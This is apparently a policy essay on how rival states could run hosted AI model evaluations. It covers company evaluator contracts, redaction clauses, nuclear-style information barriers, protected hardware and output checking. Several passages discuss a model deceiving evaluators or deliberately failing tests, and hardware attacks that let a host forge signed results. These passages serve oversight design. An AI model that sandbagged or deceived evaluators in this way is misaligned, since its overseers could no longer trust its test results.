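By autumn 2026, the leading companies were publicly promising evaluators much more freedom in embedded evaluations, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company for weeks or months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

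In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They said the companies feared for their trade secrets, and in particular that embedded staff would take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A third person said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

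A host may fear that an evaluator's staff will take ideas to a competitor. Controlling publication does little to prevent this, because staff could carry the ideas in memory. A ban on working for two companies at once addresses the fear directly. Observers could help too, but they would see the evaluator's methods and learn the findings early, and employees might speak less freely in front of them.

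*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, and that it keeps a right to sign off reports only for new firms, while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

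Anthropic's reply may describe how it behaves more accurately than what its contracts allow. A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that the company had held a veto over their review, even though METR had reviewed its risk reports for a year. Anthropic never used the veto, and the reviewers, who had started before the new policy, expected different terms in future. A government given such assurances should still ask to see the contract clause.

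Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company argued that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The METR assessment published in November left out most of its best evidence, which shows that evaluators can see much more evidence than the public does.

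Some evaluators have asked for more. Stan also described a contract, seen by Reuters and already used by companies, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. States are unlikely to sign such a clause for a visit by a rival.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their terms differ, and two of the four have described theirs in useful detail.

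Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will receive the text in advance and may request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

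The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will work with at least one. This is much broader than a right to remove secrets, because it also covers the conclusions. A host state might well ask for the same restriction, and the report would then leave out the state's most advanced models.

Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This is better than giving executives the last word, and somebody with power over the company will see the evidence. But the committee is on the host's side. A similar arrangement for a visit between states would send the full report to a committee in the host's capital and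 a redacted one to the government that sent the evaluator.

Apollo Research accepted a longer visit, with six staff for four months. According to its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

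Apollo also agreed not to publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and an employee's remark is weak evidence on its own. But when Apollo can't establish an employee's claim about OpenAI independently, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) added that if employees outside a pre-approved group approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

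The other two arrangements have different aims. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. A government should not count a report written mainly to help the host as an independent evaluation, even if the evaluator can publish freely.

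Critics complained mostly about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce said its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

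The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Whoever is right, a host that can narrow the work after signing has less need to redact, because the evaluator never reaches the awkward evidence. The agreement must therefore fix the scope of the tests as firmly as the rules for the report. Apollo had at least insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and outsiders heard about the problem within three weeks.

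### What a government evaluator may tell its ministers

A private evaluator under OpenAI's 2025 terms would need permission to brief a minister, but the British AI Security Institute is itself part of the government. It lists helping governments understand and prepare for new risks among the purposes of testing, and adds that state evaluators can bring national security expertise to the work. A company that could keep findings from ministers would defeat both purposes. A minister deciding whether to strengthen hospitals against AI-assisted hacking needs to know what a new model can do, preferably before its release, but doesn't need to know the company's training methods.

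The public can expect to learn less. When the institute wrote its account, it had published results for four large language models and had also tested several models before their release. Some of its work could hardly be published even if every company agreed, because detailed studies of how an attack might unfold often require highly sensitive information about methods and possible attackers. The institute's testing agreements with companies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much detail about a named model a minister may see.

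Under British freedom of information law, anyone may ask a government department for documents it holds. The law has exemptions for trade secrets, information given in confidence and national security. Officials decide whether these apply, and a regulator and a tribunal decide on appeal, so a company does not have the last word on whether a document in government files is released.

Withholding findings from the public will do little to reassure a rival host if the evaluator's ministers can still read them, since it fears those ministers most. The host might prefer a private evaluator under a strict contract, but a government has no reason to sponsor a visit if it isn't allowed to learn the results. The two states could agree on a main report for the evaluator's government and a much shorter public statement, with separate rules for each. For example, the main report might give a range for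 the model's score, while the public statement confirmed only that the visit took place and that the evaluator completed the agreed tests.

### Clauses for an agreement between states

The host will insist on the last word about whether confidential information can leave in writing, but the evaluator should decide what the conclusions say and how much the redactions weakened them. An agreement can meet both needs if it spells out the details that the companies' contracts often leave to goodwill.

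The agreement should include a closed list of what the host may remove, limited to host secrets that both sides identified before the visit and technical content that would help someone cause serious harm. The host should have to cite the entry that justifies each removal. The agreement should also include Apollo's rule against removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, although a host can usually find another reason. A list of things the host may never remove gives firmer protection. It could include the model version's identifier, the tests that the evaluator could not complete, the access that the host refused and the number of redactions. The host should be able to delete words but not rewrite sentences, because rewriting would leave readers unable to tell whose report they are reading. The evaluator should be free to disclose these terms, which the broad definition of confidential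 information in OpenAI's contracts would have kept confidential.

Deadlines should be set in days, as they are in the rules for chemical weapons inspections. A host state may need to translate the draft and consult several agencies, so ten working days would be reasonable for its first review. The evaluator might then have five working days to respond, and the host another five to make a final decision. The total of 20 working days is already longer than the AI Security Institute needs to run a quick automated test and report on it. The host should not be able to restart the clock by asking new questions.

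Two kinds of finding need their own timetable. If the evaluator discovers an immediate danger that extends beyond the host's premises, a short warning in a format agreed beforehand should go out within a day, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September. If the host may withhold the method of getting past a safeguard until it has made a repair, the agreement should set a final date for withholding it, because otherwise the host could keep the method secret by never making the repair. Software security researchers often allow 90 days.

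If the host does not reply by the deadline, its silence should count as consent. Under a rule that requires written approval, a host can block a report by never replying, without giving a reason. Treating silence as consent is harder to enforce at a secure site, because the file cannot leave until someone on the host's staff releases it. The agreement should therefore state what the evaluator may do if the deadline passes and the file is still inside. At a minimum, the evaluator should be allowed to give its government the main conclusions from memory and announce publicly that the host did not reply in time. The host cannot physically prevent either, so it gives up little by agreeing.

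At least one person outside the host's control should read the full text. A rival host will not send it to the evaluator's government, even in confidence, but it might let one or two named officials from that government read it at the secure site without taking notes. They would report only whether the redacted version is a fair account. A complete copy should stay at the site, sealed by both sides, in case of a later dispute. If the host refuses even this, only the evaluator can check the redactions for its government, which should then give the report less weight.

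Finally, either side may want to withdraw. METR's 2026 pilot let companies withdraw silently, which may be a reasonable concession to get volunteers to take part. Between states, silent withdrawal is acceptable only until the tests begin. A host that could silently cancel after reading the draft could in effect veto the report, so from the first day of testing the evaluator should be free to report that the host withdrew, at what stage, and what the completed tests had shown, subject to the usual removals. If the evaluator withdraws, it should return the host's material and keep its secrets, but it should be able to explain why it left. Both sides' duties of secrecy must continue after the agreement ends, or a government could withdraw just to be free to publish.

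No court will enforce these terms, so the practical way to punish a breach is to respond in kind. This works best if the two states take turns hosting each other's evaluators. A host that ignores a deadline can then expect its own evaluators to wait just as long for their report after the next visit.

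## Pass/fail results and information barriers

A host that refuses to release a model's score may still agree to say whether the score crossed a threshold. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on such arrangements since the 1990s, when the United States and Russia began to discuss how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a warhead. The inspectors needed only that one fact, but they could not simply measure the contents because, as MacArthur points out in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, any useful radiation measurement of a secret object gives a secret result. The planned solution was to put an information barrier between the measurement and the inspectors.

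### From the detector to the green light

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a typical system. The host's staff place the container beside two detectors while the inspectors watch. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show the proportions of different kinds of plutonium. A neutron counter provides the data for estimating the mass. A computer in a shielded enclosure uses both signals to calculate the exact figures, which are the host's secrets and stay inside the enclosure.

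The computer then compares each figure with a non-secret threshold that both sides agreed on beforehand. A green light on the outside means the item met the agreed conditions, and a red light means it did not. MacArthur gives the example of AVNG, a system that checks that plutonium is present, that its isotope ratio is below one threshold and that its mass is above another.

If the threshold is 2 kilograms, even a green light reveals that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The host will want a threshold far below the true mass, so that the result reveals little, and the inspectors will want one high enough to fail a container that holds only a token amount.

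Several layers of hardware, software and procedure protect the data, so that no single failure can release it. The system also collects as little data as possible, which limits what it could leak. If someone opens the enclosure while a secret item is present, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases everything. The shielding blocks signals in both directions, because a host that could send a signal in might use it to turn the light green.

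Inspectors can test the system in an open mode, where they measure a plutonium sample that is not secret and follow the whole calculation on screens. When the host brings out a secret item, they see only the lights. The open test is good evidence only if the equipment works exactly the same way in both modes, which is difficult to prove.

### Why both sides want the last look

*Information barriers and authentication* (2001) sets two conditions for an information barrier. It must not release secrets to the inspectors, and the inspectors must have reason to believe that its answer is true. The host's check of the first condition is called certification, and the inspectors' check of the second is called authentication.

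Either check is fairly easy to carry out on its own. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) says that doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. Whoever examines it last could alter it without the other side being able to find out.

If the inspectors bring the equipment, the host may fear a hidden recorder or transmitter, like the antennas that American technicians reportedly concealed in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq. New START addressed this by letting the host examine the inspectors' radiation detectors. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, explain that the inspectors had to send the detectors 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them with an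 inspector present, and it stored them in its own building between uses. These rules protected the host's secrets but gave it many opportunities to tamper with the detectors.

Kouzes and Fuller thought it more likely that the host would supply the equipment whenever the item was secret. The inspectors then have to worry about a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment accept a false item under conditions only the host knows. Ordinary testing shows whether the equipment is broken or badly designed, but it cannot rule out a hidden switch, which can stay inactive during the tests and still produce a false result in the actual inspection.

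The inspectors start from the weaker position. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host demands total confidence in certification, while the inspectors must accept "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They expect this imbalance to be offset because the host will be the inspector next time and either side can veto the design. But they assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, which a government sending evaluators to a rival cannot safely assume.

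### Joint design, random selection and split supply

One remedy is for the two sides to design the equipment together and leave out anything that either of them does not fully understand. Simplicity matters more than performance, so Kouzes and Fuller would sometimes choose an older processor over a faster one, because a modern chip has many unnecessary features and each is a place to hide something. However, joint design gives the host a thorough knowledge of the equipment, and the host could secretly study how to tamper with it. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues raised this drawback in a paper for INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop of nuclear materials specialists.

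Random selection addresses the problem of the last look. The host builds and certifies several identical copies, and the inspectors then choose one to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The host never has to let the inspectors handle the working copy in private, but it would have to decide which copies to rig before knowing which ones they will choose.

Suppose there are ten copies and the inspectors take one home. The host's best strategy is to rig five. The inspectors then use a rigged copy and take home a clean one with probability

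5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%.

If they take two home, the host does best to rig three, and its chance of success falls to

3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 17.5%.

A state that would suffer badly if caught might not accept those odds. However, the calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a rigged copy when they take it apart. Philippe and colleagues describe changes to a chip's material that leave its visible layout unchanged and that laboratories could not reliably detect at the time. The host would also normally forbid any examination of the working copy once it had measured a secret item. MacArthur and colleagues add that random selection is poorly understood in practice and can become cumbersome and expensive.

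*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer design in which the host provides the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspectors provide the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own device for reading the answer. The host knows that its hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors know what calculation they asked for. The same group had earlier chosen a reprogrammable chip for the job because it has fewer spare functions than an ordinary processor (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*). Having each side supply a different part seems a real improvement, although the inspectors still need some assurance that the host's chip runs their program faithfully.

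Vavrek and colleagues tried another approach, which is to check for tampering afterwards. Before handing over the equipment, the inspectors feed it a secret sequence of random settings and record how it responds. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and look for differences. The method detected both kinds of software tampering that the researchers tried on a gamma-ray detector in their laboratory. The inspectors must get the equipment back, which is easier to arrange for a simple detector than for one that has held secret information about a warhead.

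### What the demonstrations achieved

Engineers have built working barriers. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) describes CIVET, a system that verified warheads and warhead components in exercises run by the American energy and defence departments. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, list several later systems, including one that Britain and Norway developed. Russians took part in two demonstrations of such barriers, held around 1999 and 2000.

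None of this work has led to a barrier in a treaty. As of 2020, according to Polack and colleagues, the only radiation detector ever used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons was New START's simple neutron counter. Inspectors used it to confirm that an object was not nuclear by comparing the neutron count with an agreed threshold. Since the object was supposed to contain nothing nuclear, there was little for a barrier to hide.

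The demonstrations also showed that complex electronics are hard to trust, particularly when a manufacturer will not share its code. Commercial detectors have become less suitable over 20 years as makers have added wireless links and smartphone features. Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control". The engineers showed that a barrier can protect the host's secrets and give a correct answer when everyone is honest, but they have yet to show that it would convince a suspicious adversary, as a hosted AI evaluation would require.

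### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Philippe and colleagues proposed avoiding the barrier altogether by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both and doesn't learn how many were in the cups.

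If the cups differ, Alice can fill the buckets to match only if she guesses Bob's choice, so he catches her at least half the time. After five rounds, her chance of escaping is at most

(1/2)^5 ≈ 3%.

In the nuclear version, the cups are two warheads, one of which the inspectors already accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each warhead into a bank of detectors that the host has loaded with the negative of the expected image. The inspectors choose which detectors go with which warhead. When the warheads match, the image and its negative add up to a uniform count everywhere, so the result contains nothing the host needs to hide. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, with no electronics to rig, and inspectors may examine them afterwards.

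Under the proposal, a host that presents a false warhead may expose part of the secret image, but so may an honest host that mixes up its detectors. The 2014 results came from computer simulations, and the method also needs a first warhead that everyone agrees is real.

Two parties can already confirm that their copies of an AI model are identical, without revealing the weights, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Proving that a secret model produced a given set of answers is much harder. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters.

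Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the model writes 20,000 tokens on each, or 4 million in all. At that rate the proof would take about

4,000,000 ÷ 2,048 × 803 seconds ≈ 18 days

on one chip, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. More chips would shorten the wait. Standard versions of the method also require the host to disclose the model's architecture, and the host would see the test questions, because it runs the model itself.

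### The chemical inspectors' list

Chemical weapons inspectors already use a narrow form of reporting during real inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans these weapons, partly by checking that civilian chemical plants are not making them. Under the treaty, as quoted in OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, sampling at certain plants is to check for "the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals". Scheduled chemicals are those on the treaty's lists.

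The inspectors' main instrument separates a sample into its components and records a pattern of masses for each. Software then looks for matches in a database. With general libraries of chemical patterns, the inspectors could identify much of what a company makes, including its trade secrets. Some companies therefore insist on a restricted mode. As the OPCW Laboratory describes it, the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's own database of about 5,000 relevant compounds and leaves everything else unidentified.

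Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that OPCW inspectors bring their own instruments, which the OPCW's laboratory maintains and certifies. Nuclear inspectors lacked this advantage. Companies accept the practice from an international body, and a chemical plant contains fewer secrets than a warhead store. An evaluator from a rival state should not expect a host to accept its computers as readily.

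In the restricted mode, inspectors can't see anything that is not on the list. The OPCW Laboratory acknowledges that a plant might be making a scheduled chemical that the database lacks, and that the mode can prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. False matches are also a danger, because an accusation of making chemical weapons has serious political consequences. Inspectors can guard against false matches by sending portions of the same sample to at least two outside laboratories. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, it does not limit itself to the list. An AI agreement could similarly allow fuller access after a serious incident.

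### The same design for an AI test

An information barrier for an AI evaluation would begin with an exact question, such as "Does this version of the model, with its safeguards off, complete at least 100 of these 200 hacking tasks at the first attempt?" The two sides would agree on the tools the model may use, the time allowed, the scoring program and how to treat crashes. The evaluator would give the host a hash of the task set, so that neither side could later dispute which tasks the evaluator had used, and the host would give the evaluator a hash of the model.

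Both parties would then load their secrets into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Each party checks the attestation before handing over the key to its files. The model does the tasks, the scoring program counts the successes and compares the total with the threshold, and only the signed answer leaves the environment.

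| Part of the check | Warhead inspection | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Sealed container | Encrypted copy of the model |
| Secret data | Radiation measurements | The model's answers and exact score |
| Agreed threshold | A minimum mass of plutonium | 100 of 200 tasks |
| Open test | A plutonium sample that is not secret | A model that anyone can download |
| What comes out | Green or red light | Signed yes or no |

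The open test should work better for AI than for plutonium, because a downloadable model is free to copy and harmless to transport. The evaluator can run the model on the same tasks using its own equipment, then run it through the host's equipment with every number visible and compare the results.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that keeps both the model and the test secret and releases one overall result, which could easily be a pass or fail. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's protected processors. It worked but produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The researchers expected protected graphics chips to bring the cost down to about five times the ordinary figure.

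Their results also show that whether a model passes can depend on how it is run. To fit the model into protected memory, they compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% inside the protected environment, and 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on unprotected processors. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. With a threshold of 50%, one of these four runs would have failed. An agreement therefore has to specify the model's numerical precision and settings, and the evaluator should insist on testing the version that the host uses.

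Certification and authentication still conflict. The host must confirm that the evaluator's scoring program tests for the agreed property and not another, such as whether the model has more than a trillion parameters. The host can read this program without seeing the tasks if the two are in separate files. The evaluator must confirm that the encrypted model is the one it came to test. A hash can show that the model did not change during the visit, but not that the host presented its best model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the same weights run in evaluation and in deployment, but this helps little with a secret model unless the evaluator can also inspect the computers where the host uses it.

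### What protected hardware can guarantee

The technology has improved quickly since that prototype. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that protect the weights, prompts and answers in the processor, in graphics memory and on the links between graphics chips, since large models need several. Companies have begun to use such systems. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service that runs language models this way, and concludes that the approach is becoming practical.

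These products protect a customer's data well from a cloud company's software and remote staff, but much less well from someone who can handle the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hobbyist with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys that fully updated Intel processors use for attestation. The researchers used such a key to pass NVIDIA's check while running the work unprotected. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came within weeks of two others. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as out of scope and expect customers to trust whoever runs the building.

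In a hosted evaluation, the host runs the building and has physical access to the machines. A host that had extracted a key could forge the signed answer or read the evaluator's tasks, and the evaluator would still see a valid signature. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only machines in places known to be secure, but when the host is a rival, its site is secure only from the host's point of view. Extracting a key does not always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret of one generation of AMD server processors.

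Another problem is that the chip makers Amazon, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese host would have to trust American chips with its weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. This makes a false answer easier to detect but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any of the machines could expose the model.

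Cankaya proposes using three computers, supplied by the host, the evaluator's side and a third party, so that the two sides don't have to find one machine they both trust. The computers are kept in a guarded room on the host's premises with no outside connection. They receive the same inputs, and an answer leaves the room only if all three computers agree. The host can relay the answer through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in the signal or its timing, and the evaluator's side can check that the host didn't change the answer.

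This is probably the most promising arrangement between rivals, because it relies more on guards and cables than on trust in a chipmaker. But the host would have to load its model onto a computer that its rival had built, and no one has yet tested the whole system. If the machines disagreed, it would also be hard to tell whether the cause was cheating or a fault. A machine could leak information through deliberate faults, because each disagreement sends out one bit. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

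For now, protected hardware can help protect a hosted test from curious staff and accidental leaks, but it cannot prove to a government that a hostile state has not tampered with the machine. The evaluator therefore needs to watch the machine throughout the test and seal it whenever it is unattended.

### How chance can change the answer

A pass/fail result hides how close the score was to the line. Imagine a model that can complete 45% of all tasks of a certain kind, and a threshold of 50%. On a test of 200 tasks, it will complete 90 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) of

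√(200 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 7.04.

To reach 100, it has to be lucky by

(99.5 − 90) ÷ 7.04 ≈ 1.35

standard deviations, counting from halfway between 99 and 100 because scores are whole numbers. That happens about 9% of the time. On a test of only 50 tasks, the model needs 25 successes and averages 22.5, and it crosses the line about 28% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the figure falls below 0.1%.

Using more tasks would help, but good tasks are expensive, and the evaluator can't reuse them once the host has had a chance to see them. The two sides could instead agree to report scores near the line as "too close to call". This would reveal more about the score to the evaluator's government, but it would also prevent a chance result from causing a diplomatic dispute.

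Reruns need strict limits. A model whose true rate is 55% should cross the line, but on 50 tasks it falls short about 20% of the time. If the host can blame a technical fault and demand up to two more runs with fresh tasks, the chance that at least one of the three falls short rises to about 48%. The agreement should say in advance which faults justify a rerun, and the evaluator should report every run.

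### How yes/no answers add up

One yes/no answer about a test run reveals little about the score, but several answers about the same run can reveal it exactly. A test of 200 tasks has 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200. Each well-chosen question roughly halves the number of scores that remain possible. Seven questions can distinguish at most 2^7 = 128 scores, and eight can distinguish 2^8 = 256, so eight well-chosen questions are always enough to find the exact score.

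For a score of 137, the evaluator asks whether it is at least 100 (yes), 150 (no), 125 (yes), 137 (yes), 143 (no), 140 (no) and 138 (no). These seven answers are enough to identify the score.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI auditor in protected hardware examines private files and answers true-or-false questions, while another AI system breaks a large question into many small ones. The combined answers would be far more useful to the evaluator than a single yes or no, but they would also make it easier to reveal private information by accident. The paper suggests that the host could approve each question first. The host should also limit the total number of questions and compare each new one with the answers it has already released, much as a statistical office does before publishing averages and totals.

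### What one bit leaves out

An information barrier releases only the answer to a question that the two sides thought of beforehand. If a model fails the hacking tasks but tries to deceive the evaluator during them, the barrier releases the same "no" as it would for a model that failed without attempting deception. The evaluator's government would never learn of the attempt, which may matter more than the score.

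A badly run test can also produce a falsely reassuring result. Suppose a model would normally complete 110 of the 200 tasks, but a faulty server makes 30 of them impossible. The model would then complete about 94, and the answer would change from "yes" to "no". The parties can reduce this risk by including some easy tasks that any working model should complete, and reporting the result as "invalid" if the model fails them. They could also let the evaluator examine the error logs at the secure site, if the host removes the model's answers first.

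Deliberate underperformance is the most serious gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using protected hardware to hide the tasks from a developer that might train the model to fail them, but the model still has to read the tasks. A developer could train it to fail at hacking tasks in general, or it might fail them on purpose without being trained to. The nuclear engineers never had to solve this problem, because plutonium emits neutrons at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. The evaluator's best evidence of deliberate failure would be the model's reasoning text, which the barrier prevents the evaluator from seeing.

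A "yes" deserves more belief than a "no". A model cannot complete difficult tasks by accident, so a high score shows real ability if the equipment is genuine and the tasks were secret. A low score may show only that the model did not try. A government worried about a rival's model will usually be looking for a low score, and it should not accept one from an information barrier alone. At least one evaluator should read the transcripts at the secure site and be free to say whether the model seemed to be trying.

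## Aggregated scores and how they are checked for leaks

A host that refuses to release individual test records may still agree to release an aggregated result, such as "22 of 40 tasks". This gives the evaluator's government far more information than a pass/fail result. Totals can reveal individual results even though they don't list them, particularly when several leave the secure site. Secure data centres for statistics have the same problem with records about people and firms, and handle it with a routine called output checking.

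### From request to release

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) describes a typical centre, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs in Luxembourg. A researcher travels there to work with detailed records on a system that normally blocks internet access and copying data. The researcher then asks the manager to release specific results, and the manager checks them against guidelines before releasing or rejecting them.

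OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, releases results only after two checkers approve them, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Researchers must complete training before they can use the platform. To get results out, they explain on a form what each file shows and what protections they have already applied. Each checker sees the same results as the researcher and marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If a file needs a change, the checker explains what to change, and the researcher revises and resubmits the file.

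OpenSAFELY's checkers work independently of each other. In *Setting up output checking processes*, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) prefer to have the second checker look only at what the first has passed. This saves time, though they admit it could make the second checker overconfident. They also advise checkers to look for breaches of confidentiality and leave the quality of the research to the researchers.

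### What the checkers look for

The simplest test is a minimum group size. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two companies with a combined turnover of £1,000,000. A company that knows its own turnover is £400,000 can work out that its rival's is £600,000. If the total includes a third company, it can't. Three is therefore the smallest safe group, but data owners set minimums from 3 to 30. The usual minimum is 10, which leaves a margin of safety in case someone combines several tables.

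A total for a large group can still reveal roughly how much its biggest member contributed. Suppose a sector has 12 companies with a total turnover of £1,000 million. The largest accounts for £900 million, the second largest for £60 million and the other ten together for £40 million. The second largest can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the largest has at most £940 million, which is only £40 million above the true figure. Checkers guard against this with a dominance test. In one version, the combined turnover of the companies outside the top two must be at least an agreed percentage of the largest company's turnover. Here it is 40 ÷ 900 ≈ 4.4%, so the total would fail if the agreed percentage were 10%.

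Checkers also look for groups in which everyone or nobody has some characteristic. If all the students in a survey have tried cannabis, the result reveals that any student known to have taken part has tried it.

These tests apply to AI scores only in part. No single task can dominate a count of successes, because each task adds either 0 or 1, but one long task could easily dominate the total number of tokens the model used. A score of 40 out of 40 reveals the result of every task. The minimum group size needs more care, because AI evaluators are often most interested in small counts and extremes. Statisticians rarely have this problem because, as Green and colleagues point out, good statistics usually require many observations and few extreme values anyway. If a model completes only 3 of the 40 hardest hacking tasks, those successes may be the most important finding of the visit, and a rule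 against counts below 10 would suppress them. The count does not reveal which three tasks the model completed, so an agreement should apply the minimum to the number of tasks in the group, not the number of successes.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Some centres apply such tests as fixed rules, while others treat them as rules of thumb. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, favour the second approach, under which a researcher may ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing confidential and matters to the research, and if such requests are rare. For example, Griffiths and colleagues note that centres often release counts of two or three cases of a cancer for the whole UK, because it is almost impossible to work out who the patients are.

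Alves and Ritchie cite a survey of 12 centres that found them evenly split between the two approaches. Alves and Ritchie add that, in their experience, most organisations that claim to have fixed rules relax them when it suits. Green and colleagues report that by 2020 most European centres said they relied on judgement, with France an exception.

A checker can also use judgement to refuse a table that passes every test, and the checker's decision is final. When the parties are rivals, the rules for refusal should be as fixed as the agreed list of secrets, and the checker should use judgement only to allow a release.

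Software can help make refusals predictable. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a free program that runs the tests for group size and dominance while the researcher works, and records the reasons for any failure. Its code is public, so two rival states could inspect it, agree on the settings and each run it on the same table. But a table that passes has met only minimum standards, and a person still has to review it.

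### Refusals, delays and errors

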